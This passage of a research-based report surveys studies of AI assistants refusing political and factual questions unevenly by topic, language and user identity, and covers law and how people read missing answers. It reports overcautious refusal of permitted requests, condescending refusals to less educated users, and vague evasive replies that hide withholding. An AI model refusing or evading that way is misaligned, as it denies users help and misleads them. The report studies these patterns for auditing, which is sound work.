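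Anthropic's models have also changed since. In June 2026, the company published a system card, a document describing a new model and its tests, with separate sections on political bias and election integrity. By September, when Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) introduced Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the Claude models in the table were no longer the company's newest, so their refusal rates are best treated as a record of 2025.

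### Users who reveal their politics

Unlike the two companies, which varied the request, Timoneda varied the user. The experiment used 7,500 scripted English conversations with six systems about abortion, Catalan independence, climate change, Nazism and whether pineapple belongs on pizza. Timoneda registered the plan in July 2026, before collecting the data, and published the results in September.

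In a typical conversation, the user greeted the assistant, explained why they were thinking about the topic, and gave their view over several messages. On abortion, a strongly conservative user wanted a complete ban, a strongly liberal one wanted abortion to be "legal, full stop", and three others held views in between. Each user then asked "So should abortion be legal?" and pressed twice for a direct answer. For comparison, other users opened with the question and revealed nothing about themselves.

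Timoneda ran 50 conversations for each combination of system, topic and political identity. Because the final questions were identical, consistent differences in the answers must come from earlier in the conversation. Two LLM judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, decided whether each answer took a position, and they agreed 93.9 percent of the time. Both judges were also among the systems tested, but the main results were similar when Timoneda used either judge alone.

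The table gives the results for abortion. An abstention here is any answer that did not take a position.

| Model | Abstentions, all users | Took a position, strongly liberal users | Took a position, strongly conservative users |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7 percent | 90 percent | 76 percent |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76 percent | 26 percent | 16 percent |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78 percent | 31 percent | 9 percent |
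| Grok 4.3 | 85 percent | 24 percent | 14 percent |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92 percent | 5 percent | 35 percent |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100 percent | 0 percent | 0 percent |

The systems differed in which users they abstained with most. GPT-5.5, DeepSeek and Mistral abstained more often with conservatives. Claude abstained less often with strongly conservative users, taking a position in 35 percent of its answers to them and about 3 percent of its answers to everyone else. Grok's abstention rate showed no steady trend from liberal to conservative users, and Gemma never took a position with anyone.

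Some of Claude's answers to conservatives favoured legal abortion and others favoured restrictions, so it did not always agree with the conservatives it answered. Earlier in the conversation, when these users called for a ban with no exceptions, Claude always argued for exceptions such as rape or ectopic pregnancy. It may have been more likely to take a position because it was already disputing theirs.

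The strongly conservative and strongly liberal scripts also differ in more than their political views. The conservative user calls abortion murder, while the liberal user talks mainly about healthcare and lost rights. The result could therefore reflect how forcefully the user spoke as well as their politics.

The difference seems to have extended beyond abortion. After discussing abortion, the users asked whether people should have free access to guns, a topic they hadn't mentioned before. Claude took a position in 57 answers to strongly conservative users and only 15 to strongly liberal ones. It may have inferred the users' wider politics, or it may be more likely to take a position after already taking one in the same conversation.

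Users who did get an answer on abortion could get opposite answers. On a scale from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases), DeepSeek's answers averaged 0.1 for strongly conservative users and 8.2 for strongly liberal ones. This gap remains under one of Timoneda's two checks on missing answers, but not under the stricter one. Counting abstentions alone would suggest that DeepSeek treated the two groups fairly similarly.

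#### Other topics and versions

The pattern for one topic did not always carry over to another. On Catalan independence, Claude abstained 96 percent of the time, and the rate barely differed between users. Grok took a position in 56 percent of its answers to strong supporters of Spanish unity, but in only 5 percent of its answers to strong supporters of independence. This gap is wider than any in the abortion table.

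Users who pressed for an answer often got one. DeepSeek took a position on Catalan independence in 19 percent of its first replies, 95 percent after the user pressed once, and 97 percent after the user pressed again. The overall abstention rates combine all three replies, so they understate how often someone who asked only once would get a reply that took no position.

The pattern can also change when a company releases a new version of its model. Timoneda ran the same abortion scripts on Grok 3 in February 2026 and on Grok 4.3 in July, and compared the results using GPT-5.5 as the only judge.

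| User | Grok 3 took a position | Grok 4.3 took a position |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly liberal | 23 percent | 29 percent |
| Moderately liberal | 29 percent | 15 percent |
| Undecided | 0 percent | 7 percent |
| Moderately conservative | 13 percent | 33 percent |
| Strongly conservative | 1 percent | 16 percent |

Grok 3 answered liberals far more often than conservatives, but Grok 4.3 answered moderate conservatives most often. An audit of one version can therefore be badly out of date within months. The comparison doesn't show whether xAI intended the change.

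### When the missing answer is a fact

On abortion, most of these gaps come from opinions that Claude didn't give. Balanced accounts count as refusals here, so a liberal user whom Claude "refused" may still have read a full explanation of both sides. The results therefore don't show that conservatives learned more facts about abortion than liberals.

A reply without a verdict can still lean one way. In an earlier pilot with a GPT model, a person had scored 700 answers about abortion on the same scale. The LLM judges later excluded 555 of these answers, nearly all because the judges found no position in them. The person had given 347 of the excluded answers a 5, the midpoint, and the other 208 a 6 or 7, which leans toward legal abortion. Some users may have noticed a slight lean that the judges' categories did not capture.

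Climate change is a better test of whether refusals withhold facts, because the users asked whether humans are the main cause and whether the threat is serious. Five of the six systems almost never abstained. The sixth, Gemma, took a position in at least 96 percent of its answers to users who accepted the science or were undecided, but in only 52 and 58 percent of its answers to the two groups of sceptics. In a separate test on vaccine safety, Gemma abstained in 47 percent of its answers to strongly sceptical users and in at most 5 percent of its answers to anyone else.

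Gemma therefore withheld a clear answer most often from the people who doubted that answer. The exact rates are uncertain, because the judges disagreed about more than a quarter of Gemma's climate answers and GPT-5.5 alone judged the vaccine answers. But the pattern appeared on both topics and is the strongest sign in the experiment that a user's views can affect their access to facts.

Grok never abstained on climate change or vaccines, but its answers were not always accurate. It agreed that the warming was mostly natural and the threat exaggerated in 22 percent of its climate answers to one group of sceptics and 31 percent of those to the other. Those sceptics might have been better off if it had abstained, as Gemma sometimes did.

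Refusals were also very rare on Nazism, where only two of 2,608 classified answers took no position. All six systems condemned Nazism even when the user was sympathetic to it. On pizza, GPT, Claude and Grok abstained in at most 1 percent of their first replies. Mistral abstained in 58 percent, but the judges often disagreed about whether a joking reply counted as an answer. When they took a position on pizza, all six systems tended to agree with the user, so Timoneda concludes that their restraint on political topics is a policy rather than an inability to take sides.

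### Requests that clash with the user's politics

An earlier study, *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (Li, Chen and Saphra, 2024), varied both the request and the user, which can reveal patterns that varying only one would miss. It sent more than 225,000 requests to GPT-3.5, then the model behind free ChatGPT. Each conversation began with a short biography of the user, followed by a request the model might refuse, such as to defend gun control or to argue for dismantling public healthcare. The study counted both open refusals and changes of subject.

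| Request | Abstentions, conservative users | Abstentions, liberal users | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative-leaning | 44 percent | 76 percent | 60 percent |
| Liberal-leaning | 68 percent | 40 percent | 54 percent |
| Average | 56 percent | 58 percent | |

Most of the effect disappears in the averages. Conservative and liberal users received almost the same number of abstentions overall, and the two kinds of request differed by only 6 points. But each group had much more trouble getting arguments for the other side's position than for its own, by 24 points for conservatives and 36 for liberals. GPT-3.5 would have been less helpful to a conservative who wanted to understand the case for gun control than to a liberal who already agreed with it.

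These rates are much higher than an ordinary user would have seen, because Li and colleagues kept only requests that the model had refused for at least one, but not all, of 22 trial users. Comparing the rates between users is still informative, since all of them made the same requests.

The model seemed to infer users' politics from indirect clues. The researchers wrote biographies for fans of every American football team and measured whether GPT-3.5's refusals for each team's fans were more like its refusals for conservatives or for liberals. Teams with more Republican fans tended to get the more conservative pattern, with a correlation of 0.42. Mentioning a favourite team could therefore have changed which political arguments the model would write.

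The results for age, sex and ethnicity are less certain. For requests involving dangerous or otherwise restricted information, the model abstained more often for women than for men, and more often for Asian-American users than for other groups. But each group had only five biographies, which ChatGPT itself had written. Abstention rates for restricted information also differed significantly between two sets of biographies for the same ethnic group, so some of the apparent differences between groups may come from details in particular biographies.

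How the model abstained also varied with the user's age. Users aged 13 to 17 received the fewest stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", because the model more often changed the subject or gently redirected them. A study that searched only for stock phrases would have missed many of these evasions.

### Education and English

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) gave GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B multiple-choice questions with known answers, 1,000 from science exams and 817 about common misconceptions. Before each question, the researchers placed a short biography that indicated the user's education, English proficiency or country of origin. They counted any reply that did not choose an answer as a refusal.

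| Model | Refusals, no biography | Refusals, less educated non-native speakers of English |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.61 percent | almost 11 percent |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.95 percent | 1.83 percent |
| GPT-4 | 0.19 percent | 0.03 percent |

Only Claude refused these users more often. In one reply, it told a user that the terms in the question were outside "the scope of your life experiences in your small village". Claude answered many of the same questions correctly for other users, so it wasn't refusing for lack of knowledge. The questions it refused to answer for less educated users from Iran or Russia included some about nuclear power, anatomy, women's health and the September 11 attacks.

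Poole-Dayan and colleagues also found condescending or mocking language in 43.74 percent of Claude's refusals to less educated users, compared with less than 1 percent of its refusals to highly educated users. Such a reply could discourage someone from asking again, though the researchers did not study real users.

All three models also gave fewer correct answers on the misconception questions when the user was less educated or a non-native speaker. GPT-4 almost never refused these users, so its main failing with them was wrong answers.

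The biographies make the size of the effect hard to judge. A language model wrote most of the ones about education and English proficiency, and the researchers acknowledge that these contained stereotypes. Few real users write a paragraph about their schooling before asking a science question. Assistants that remember earlier conversations may gather similar information about a user, but it would be more scattered and less exaggerated.

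### Evidence from newer models

Later work suggests that some of these differences have shrunk. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested 16 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. They gave the models 15 identities based on gender, race, religion and disability, then asked them to judge whether a text was polite, whether it was offensive, or whether one sentence followed from another. Because none of these tasks was harmful, every refusal was a mistake.

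Newer Llama and Qwen models made this mistake much less often. When asked to rate offensive language, Llama 2 13B refused 87.36 percent of the time, Llama 3 8B 23.45 percent and Llama 3.2 3B 0.10 percent. Qwen 2.5 32B never refused. By contrast, Google's later Gemma 2 9B refused 13.18 percent of these requests, up from 0.19 percent for the original Gemma 7B.

Black and white identities caused the most refusals on average, at 14.67 and 12.34 percent, compared with 4.24 percent for an able-bodied person. Since both racial identities had high rates, mentioning race may have mattered more than which race was mentioned. The choice of task and model also had a large effect, and Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that earlier studies probably overestimated the effect of identity.

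The researchers told the models to adopt an identity, whereas users revealed their own in the earlier studies, so this is not a direct replication. A model might refuse to speak as a Black person but still answer a Black user. The models were also small or medium-sized, so the improvement may not apply to the largest commercial assistants.

Timoneda tested much newer models in conditions closer to ordinary use, but asked for verdicts, whereas Li and colleagues asked for arguments and proposals. According to Timoneda, other researchers in 2026 also found that models shift their opinions when users reveal their politics. There is therefore fairly strong evidence that a user's politics can affect an assistant's replies, but much weaker evidence on whether current assistants give everyone the same political facts.

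### Testing political facts

A test of that question would use facts that anyone can check, such as court rulings, election results and votes in parliament. It would include equal numbers of favourable and unfavourable facts about each party and use similar wording for all the questions. Users would reveal a randomly assigned political identity while discussing an unrelated topic, so that the earlier conversation did not contain the answer. A baseline group would reveal no identity.

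The auditor would need to repeat each question in new conversations. The judge would record whether each reply contained the requested fact, and record any political verdict separately. A balanced reply that included the fact would count as an answer. If the assistant gave a fact to one group of users but repeatedly withheld it from another, ignorance would be an unlikely explanation, as it was for Claude 3 Opus.

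An audit would have to report refusal rates for every combination of the user's party and the party in the question. Suppose two parties each have 100 documented facts, 40 of them unfavourable, and an assistant withholds 10 of the unfavourable facts about a user's own party. Supporters of each party would see 30 unfavourable facts out of 90 (33 percent) about their own party and 40 out of 100 (40 percent) about the other. The refusal rate would be 5 percent for both groups of users and for questions about either party, so an auditor who compared only those totals would find no difference.

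## Why do refusals cluster, and when is that justified?

Refusals cluster because developers and governments shape a model at several points, and they worry about some subjects more than others. A model is trained on source texts, human ratings and company rules, then deployed with a system prompt and filters. Some of these influences make a refusal depend on the topic of the question, while others make it depend on what the answer would say. An analyst can often correct for the information lost when refusals depend on the topic, but rarely when they depend on the answer.

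### Source texts

When a language has little text on a subject, a model may lack the information to answer. It should then lack favourable and unfavourable facts alike, so its refusals depend on the topic rather than on whether the answer is favourable. Censorship removes mainly unfavourable text, so a model trained on what remains might refuse for lack of information more often when the true answer is unfavourable, even though nobody trained it to refuse.

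State media can also fill the gap, and then the model gives a slanted answer instead of refusing. The most detailed evidence comes from *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a set of six studies in *Nature*. The researchers collected about 730,000 Chinese articles that the state had scripted or selected, then looked for the same wording in a large public collection of Chinese web text. More than 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 percent of the collection, about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents about some political leaders and institutions, up to 24 percent matched. Only 12 percent of the matches came from known government or news sites, so a developer who excluded those sites would still keep most of this text.

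To measure the effect, the researchers gave the open-weight model Llama 2 13B extra training on scripted articles. After 6,400 articles, almost 80 percent of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's. When asked, the original model called China an autocracy, but the model trained on 64,000 articles denied this. Training on ordinary Chinese web text also made the model's answers more favourable to the government, but by less.

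They then looked for signs of the same influence in commercial models. Research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to questions about China in Chinese and English, without knowing which was which, and judged the Chinese version more favourable to the government 75.3 percent of the time. For questions on other subjects, the figure was about half. Across 37 countries, where the press was less free, commercial models also tended to favour the government more in the local language. That last result is a correlation, and the companies keep their training data secret, so the cause is less certain than in the Llama experiment.

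Messing, one of the researchers, says the commercial tests date from 2023 and 2024. In a later check, newer models completed memorised state-media phrases at higher rates than older ones, so the influence has probably not faded. But the *Nature* study measured slant rather than refusal. Its test of memorised phrases left out those that models refused to complete, on average 63 of 1,000 state-media phrases and 40 of 993 ordinary ones.

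Thin sources and state influence often occur together. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state media makes up a substantial share of web text in several smaller languages, reaching 17.8 percent in Uyghur. Web search may not fix this. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) found that when people in 16 countries asked AI systems questions in the national language, 16.7 percent of the citations to their country's own outlets went to state-controlled ones, compared with 6 percent when they asked in English. An assistant that searches in the local language may therefore answer more questions but rely more on the government's account.

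### Human ratings that reward caution

If the human raters who help shape a model dislike a harmful answer much more than a needless refusal, the model learns to be cautious. Suppose a good answer earns 1 point, a refusal 0 and a harmful answer −20. When 3 percent of the answers on a subject would be harmful, answering earns 0.37 points on average. When 6 percent would be harmful, answering loses 0.26 points on average, so the model does better by refusing. So a small difference in risk between two subjects can cause a large difference in refusals, even if no rule names either subject.

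Raters judge what a reply says, but a model usually starts refusing in its first few words, before it has written an answer. The model therefore has to base the refusal on the topic and wording of the request, so training on cautious ratings mostly makes refusals depend on the topic.

Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, tried to distinguish such safety refusals from political censorship. Half of the 3,600 prompts in their dataset, PSP (Politically Sensitive Prompts), come from tweets that the platform removed or withheld, sometimes at a government's request. The other half come from prompts that are sensitive in China, which the researchers adapted to other countries. They sent the prompts to seven models, then asked the models whether they could answer questions about the same topics. They reasoned that this second request contained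 nothing harmful, so a model that still refused was censoring the topic.

| Model | Refusals, original prompts | Refusals, neutral questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.1 percent | 26.7 percent |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 38.7 percent | 4.8 percent |
| GPT-4o | 37.4 percent | 7.0 percent |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.5 percent | 0.9 percent |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B | 25.8 percent | 11.8 percent |
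| OLMo 7B | 21.0 percent | 2.2 percent |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 20.5 percent | 7.0 percent |

Refusals fell by more than half for every model, which suggests that most refusals depended on the particular request and not on the topic alone. The 26.7 percent refusal rate for Llama 3.1 8B is unreliable because the researchers calculated it from only 13 percent of the neutral questions. The model gave irrelevant or nonsensical replies to the other 87 percent.

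The study's two categories don't separate motives as cleanly as its title implies. When a model replies that it can't answer questions about a topic, it may lack the knowledge, or it may have learned an overly broad safety rule. A refusal can also be political even if the model answers a neutral version of the question. Qwen declined to explain how to challenge the "One China" principle in international forums to strengthen Taiwan's claims to sovereignty, but it explained how to challenge the European Union's authority to strengthen France's. Both are ordinary diplomatic aims, so safety concerns don't easily explain the difference.

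Yadav and colleagues found that models refused prompts about China and Russia most and complied most often with those about the United States and France. These results count against their conclusion that refusals do not differ between countries. Their finding on model size is more convincing. Llama 3.1 8B refused three times as often as OLMo 7B, a similarly sized model, and the researchers attribute such differences to the developers' safety methods.

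### Written company rules

Companies also write rules for what their models should refuse, and use them in training. A rule can name a topic, such as elections, or a kind of request, such as help with organising a protest. It can also depend on the content of the answer. For instance, a rule against accusing a living person of a crime blocks a damaging answer but allows a flattering one.

Outsiders seldom see the full rules, but they can look for signs of them by changing one feature of a request at a time. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, using lawful, nonviolent requests about 18 policies, such as pension reform. They changed only the city names and the word for the government, so that the same request concerned China, a foreign democracy or a fictional place.

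Four Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6) refused 86.1 percent of the English requests about China, 24.0 percent of those about foreign democracies and 28.5 percent of those about fictional places. Kimi, for example, gave detailed advice on organising a petition in Canada but directed the user to official channels when the petition was in China. Four American models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, refused 22.9 percent of requests about China and none about the democracies.

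Liu and colleagues also varied whether the user supported or opposed the government, and whether they wanted to organise other people or work alone. The table shows how often the Chinese models refused, averaged over all three settings.

| Request | User supports the government | User opposes the government |
|---|---|---|
| Research or write alone | 23.6 percent | 41.7 percent |
| Organise other people | 53.7 percent | 65.7 percent |

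A request to organise people raised refusals by about 27 percentage points, and opposition to the government raised them by 15, so the kind of request mattered more than its political slant. This resembles earlier findings on Chinese social media, where censors were more likely to remove posts that could bring people together than posts that only criticised the government. But the models refused 41.7 percent of requests that only asked for criticism of the government, so a user would still get less criticism than praise.

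The models could tell these requests apart. When Liu and colleagues asked them in Chinese to label the requests instead of fulfilling them, three of the four models correctly classified solo criticism as involving no organising 95.2 percent of the time. The fourth, Doubao, refused to label some of the requests. The researchers suggest that a company may draw its limits too widely if it faces a heavier penalty for a forbidden answer than for a needless refusal. Safety training on related subjects and state media in the training data could also contribute, but the experiment can't separate these causes.

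The study also does not show that, compared with American models, Chinese models refuse political requests more than other harmful ones. That comparison was statistically inconclusive, and the difference disappeared when the researchers left out GPT-4o and Gemini.

### System prompts and filters

A system prompt can add restrictions without further training. Refusals may then depend on the topic, if the prompt says to avoid elections, or on the answer, if it forbids saying anything negative about a client. Companies can change the prompt overnight. Waight and colleagues mention that xAI acknowledged a change to Grok's response software that had steered the chatbot towards a particular political topic.

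A filter's effect depends on what it checks. A filter that checks only the prompt has to act on the topic, as Gemini's election block did in 2024, while one that checks the draft reply can act on its content, as Yandex's Alice did with its answer about Bucha. But a topic filter can still favour one side. If most documented facts about a massacre reflect badly on a government, blocking prompts that contain the word "massacre" protects that government, even though the filter doesn't check the answers.

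Who encounters a restriction also depends on whether it comes from a filter or from the model's training. Liu and colleagues point out that a filter affects only the company's own service, but a foreign firm's product built on a Chinese open-weight model might keep any refusals the model learned in training.

### Laws and policies that affect refusals

China's rules encourage refusal most directly. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in effect since August 15, 2023, require providers to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability. Liu and colleagues still described them as part of the regulatory framework in September 2026. Because checking every answer is hard, refusing a whole topic is safer for the provider, so a law about content can lead to refusals of whole topics.

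Before the 2024 elections, Google voluntarily announced that it would restrict election questions out of caution. The limits may have loosened by June 2026, when Gemini 3.5 Flash refused few if any of the voting questions in a test by de la Fuente and colleagues. But that test may have bypassed a filter in Google's own app, so it is unclear what limits still apply there.

OpenAI discourages refusal in its Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for how its models should behave. When OpenAI revised the document in early 2025, it wrote in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that no idea is inherently off limits, and that models should give thoughtful answers to politically sensitive questions unless they would cause significant harm. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* quotes that version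 as saying that "refusing to discuss a topic is itself a form of agenda". Kowatek's *OpenAI pledges that its models won’t censor viewpoints* reports that it also contained a warning against avoiding topics in ways that could exclude viewpoints from public life "if repeated at scale".

OpenAI's August 18, 2026 update to the Model Spec clarifies how models should handle false premises and adds a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" (*Model Release Notes*, 2026). The notes mention no change to the policy on political topics.

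In the United States, a July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, told federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The White House budget office issued guidance to agencies that December. These requirements apply to government purchases and don't directly govern what companies offer the public. Neutrality also leaves developers a choice, since a model can treat two parties alike by answering questions about both or by refusing to answer questions about either.

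On July 1, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published a draft policy statement that would apply to consumer products. Under the draft, companies that distort their AI systems' outputs to serve undisclosed ideological aims could be violating Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* traces the draft to an executive order about state laws that lead developers to alter a model's outputs. The draft could also affect companies that train chatbots not to discriminate against particular groups, according to Rozen and Godoy (2026) in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law*.

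The FTC accepted comments until July 31 and does not appear to have issued a final version by early December 2026. The digital rights group EFF (2026) urged the agency to withdraw the draft, arguing that the FTC would become the judge of which outputs are accurate enough, in violation of the First Amendment, and that vague rules would make it easier to pressure developers improperly. A vague rule could also increase refusals, because a company that risks prosecution for a disputed answer but not for a refusal may decide it is safest to say less about disputed subjects.

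### When uneven refusal is justified

An assistant should sometimes refuse more often on one subject or in one language than another. Where it has few sources, its answer may be little better than a guess. Models in the *HealMed* medical test were much less accurate in Zulu than in English, so an assistant that declined more medical questions in Zulu might serve its users better than one that answered equally often in both. But it would also give Zulu speakers less help, so developers have good reason to improve the sources as well as the refusals.

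The harm an error can do matters too. A wrong registration deadline can keep someone from voting, while a refusal that links to the election office delays them by a minute. This supports declining to state a date from memory, but not declining to describe a candidate's voting record, since a user has time to check the record and can still vote if part of the description is wrong.

A third justification is that helping with a request could put someone in danger. A petition that is routine in Toronto may attract the police in Beijing, and an assistant usually can't verify where the user is or how well they understand the risk. Critics can reply that a local organiser probably understands the danger better than the assistant does. The assistant could respect that knowledge by giving the requested help with a warning. The case for refusal is stronger when helping would expose other people, for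 example by naming those who attended a protest.

The main objection to these reasons is that companies and models apply them selectively, as the Oversight Board found with the models' supposed rules against political flyers. Even a good reason can't explain the pattern of an assistant's refusals if the assistant follows it only for certain governments.

### Would the same reason, applied evenly, produce the same pattern?

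An auditor can judge a reason for refusing by asking whether it would produce the same pattern of refusals if the assistant applied it evenly. To do this, the auditor states the reason as a general rule, works out which other requests it covers, and checks whether the assistant refuses those too.

Gemini's election limits in 2024 do poorly on this test. Google's reason was caution about elections, which applies to every country in the European Union. Yet when Haman and Školník asked for ratings of each country's parties, Gemini often answered for Cyprus but never for Spain. Caution could justify answering for both countries or refusing for both, but it doesn't explain treating them differently. The most likely cause is a crude filter, so failing the test doesn't necessarily mean that the company favours one side.

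Llama 4 Maverick's references to local law fail more clearly, because it refused to write flyers about China's leader but not about Turkey's.

The Chinese models in Liu and colleagues' experiment are a harder case. A lack of sources can't explain their refusals, because they refused requests about a fictional town, on which no model has real sources, far less often than requests about China. Danger to the user is a more plausible reason. The refusals of pro-government requests don't rule it out, since even a march in support of the government could get someone into trouble if the authorities hadn't approved it. But refusals meant to protect users should be similarly common for Iran or Belarus. The experiment compared China only with democracies and fictional places, so it can't show whether the refusals protect people under all repressive governments or shield one government. The same limit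 applies to the American models, which also refused more often when the request concerned China.

A refusal can pass the test and still be wrong. Suppose a company tells its assistant to follow the speech laws of whichever country a question concerns. Even if the assistant applied this rule evenly, it would block criticism of governments that ban it and allow criticism of those that don't. The refusals would match the reason for them, but repressive governments would still get extra protection from criticism by users everywhere. The test can identify reasons that don't explain what an assistant does. People then have to decide whether the real reason is acceptable, which they can only do if the company tells them what it is.

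### Telling users why an answer is missing

Users currently often have little evidence for judging whether refusals are justified. Liu and colleagues point out that researchers can find and count deleted social media posts, whereas only the user who receives a refusal can see it. The reason an assistant gives for refusing may also be wrong.

Under the FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a company might avoid a charge of deception by stating clearly that its model puts other aims ahead of what users asked for or would expect. EFF objects that such disclaimers would make the constitutional problem worse. They also might not help users much, because users can't tell from a general notice in the terms of service which answers are missing.

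A notice attached to each refusal would be more useful. It could give the reason, whether a lack of reliable information, a company policy or a legal restriction, and name the policy or law. This should be practical for filters, because the software that blocks a reply can record which rule it applied. It is much harder for refusals learned in training, where there may be no single rule to record. For those, a company could publish its policies along with refusal rates for matched questions about different countries, parties and languages.

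Companies can disclose only so much about refusals. A detailed notice could help someone get around a filter that blocks weapons instructions, though naming only the general category would reveal little. A company in a country with strict censorship may also be unable to say that the law required a refusal.

Evasions are also a problem because the system may not detect that anything is missing. When Liu and colleagues repeated their experiment in Chinese, the Chinese models evaded 23 percent of the political requests, compared with about 2 percent in English. A notice that appears only after an open refusal would not appear with any of these replies.

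## What do people conclude when an assistant does not answer?

Uneven refusals mislead people who don't notice the gaps, don't correct for them and don't find the answers elsewhere. Experiments suggest that many people infer too little from missing information and seldom look for it. Most of this evidence comes from laboratory games and a study of internet censorship in China rather than from research on AI. The chatbot studies described here measure satisfaction, perceived accuracy and continued use, but not what people come to believe about a government or party.

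### Noticing the gap

Users can tell that an answer is missing when an assistant openly refuses, but they have to work that out for themselves when it evades. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared how people react to the two. In the study, 480 people in the United States rated 3,840 replies to potentially harmful requests. Participants read each request along with an innocent or malicious reason for making it, then saw a reply that GPT-4o had written in advance. Some replies were bare refusals, such as "I can't answer that." Others covered the general subject but deliberately left out the specifics, and never mentioned a refusal. The researchers call this "partial compliance", but it is a form of evasion.

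Participants liked full answers best and bare refusals least. Vague replies lowered ratings of helpfulness, satisfaction, transparency and willingness to use the assistant again less than half as much as bare refusals did. The transparency result is odd, because the vague replies concealed that the model was withholding information. Participants may have missed the evasion, or they may have thought that a refusal without a reason was even less transparent.

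Zheng and colleagues recommend vague replies to withhold dangerous details without annoying people. This may suit a question about weapons, but a user who asks how a court ruled on a minister's case could be left fairly satisfied with a vague reply that doesn't contain the ruling.

People who do notice a refusal may not see it as part of a pattern. Someone who asked ChatGPT only for the Trump poem in 2023, for example, would have seen one refusal and a neutral-sounding rule. Users may also be slow to suspect a motive. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites research in which people saw chatbots as less biased than human sources and less intent on persuading them.

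### Should users read silence as bad news?

Economists have argued that withholding information should fool nobody. Suppose inspectors grade every restaurant in a city from 1 to 5, with equal numbers in each grade, and each restaurant chooses whether to display its grade. Restaurants with a 5 will display it. Customers can then work out that the hidden grades average 2.5, so restaurants with a 4 gain by displaying theirs too. That lowers the average hidden grade to 2, so restaurants with a 3 have a reason to display theirs, and then those with a 2 do as well. Only restaurants with a 1 have nothing to gain, so customers can treat any missing grade as a 1. Economists call this unravelling, and Paul Milgrom and Sanford Grossman each published a version of the argument in 1981.

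The argument works only if restaurants can prove their grades at almost no cost and customers are extremely sceptical of any restaurant that doesn't. *Naivety about hidden information* (Montero and Sheth, 2019) notes that earlier research finds people too trusting for this to work.

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the argument in a laboratory game. A sender had private information and could reveal or withhold it, and a receiver had to act on whatever the sender revealed. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on what they expected receivers to do, and on average their expectations were accurate. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders had withheld, unless they got repeated feedback. An assistant's users rarely get such feedback, because nobody shows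 them the missing answer afterwards.

Suspicion may not be enough to protect people either. In a related experiment, Jin, Luca and Martin (*Complex Disclosure*, 2018) required senders to tell the truth but let them make their reports as complicated as they liked. Senders chose complicated reports more than half the time. Receivers understood that complexity was a way to hide bad news but still made systematic mistakes in judging the reports, so most of the obfuscation worked. A long, evasive reply from an assistant could mislead a suspicious reader in a similar way.

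People are also less sceptical when the sceptical conclusion is unwelcome. Hagenbach and Saucet (2022), in *Motivated Skepticism*, analysed 2,000 games in which a sender knew a rank and sent a true but possibly vague message about it. The receiver guessed the rank and earned more for a closer guess. In some games the rank meant nothing, while in others it reflected the receiver's performance on an IQ test. Receivers were less sceptical of vague messages when scepticism implied that they had done badly on the test. When it implied that they had done well, they were about as sceptical as in the games with meaningless ranks. By analogy, a party's supporters might be less sceptical when an assistant declines questions about their party, but the experiment did not test political beliefs.

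#### When suspicion is the wrong response

A restaurant that hides its grade has an obvious motive, but an assistant might refuse because of a crude filter or a lack of information, so treating every refusal as bad news can also mislead. In the earlier example of party B, which has 100 documented facts, 40 of them unfavourable, what users should conclude from a refusal depends heavily on its cause.

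| What the assistant declines | Unfavourable share, ignoring refusals | Unfavourable share, reading every refusal as bad news |
|---|---|---|
| 20 unfavourable facts | 25 percent | 40 percent |
| 50 facts chosen by coin flip (20 unfavourable, 30 others) | 40 percent | 70 percent |
| 20 favourable or neutral facts | 50 percent | 60 percent |

The true share is 40 percent in all three cases. Complete suspicion gives the right answer in the first case and makes matters worse in the other two, and a user usually can't tell which case applies. Hagenbach and Saucet cite earlier experiments in which unravelling failed more often when the sender was less likely to have the information. Users likewise can't be sure whether an assistant is withholding a fact or doesn't have it.

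#### How refusals affect trust in other answers

*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee et al., 2026) tested whether refusals change how people judge an assistant's other answers. In February 2026, the researchers showed 599 American adults 18 questions each, with replies that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had written in advance. Some replies were true and some were false. Depending on the group, none, two or four of the 18 replies were refusals. The questions came from a test of common misconceptions, and the researchers left out polarising topics such as politics and religion.

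Participants who saw refusals gave the remaining answers the same accuracy ratings as participants who saw none. They seem to have treated each refusal as information about that question, without concluding that the assistant was more careful or less capable in general.

Uneven refusals can mislead users even when every answer they receive is true, so measuring perceived accuracy is not enough. A study of bias would also need to ask people what they think the missing answers contain.

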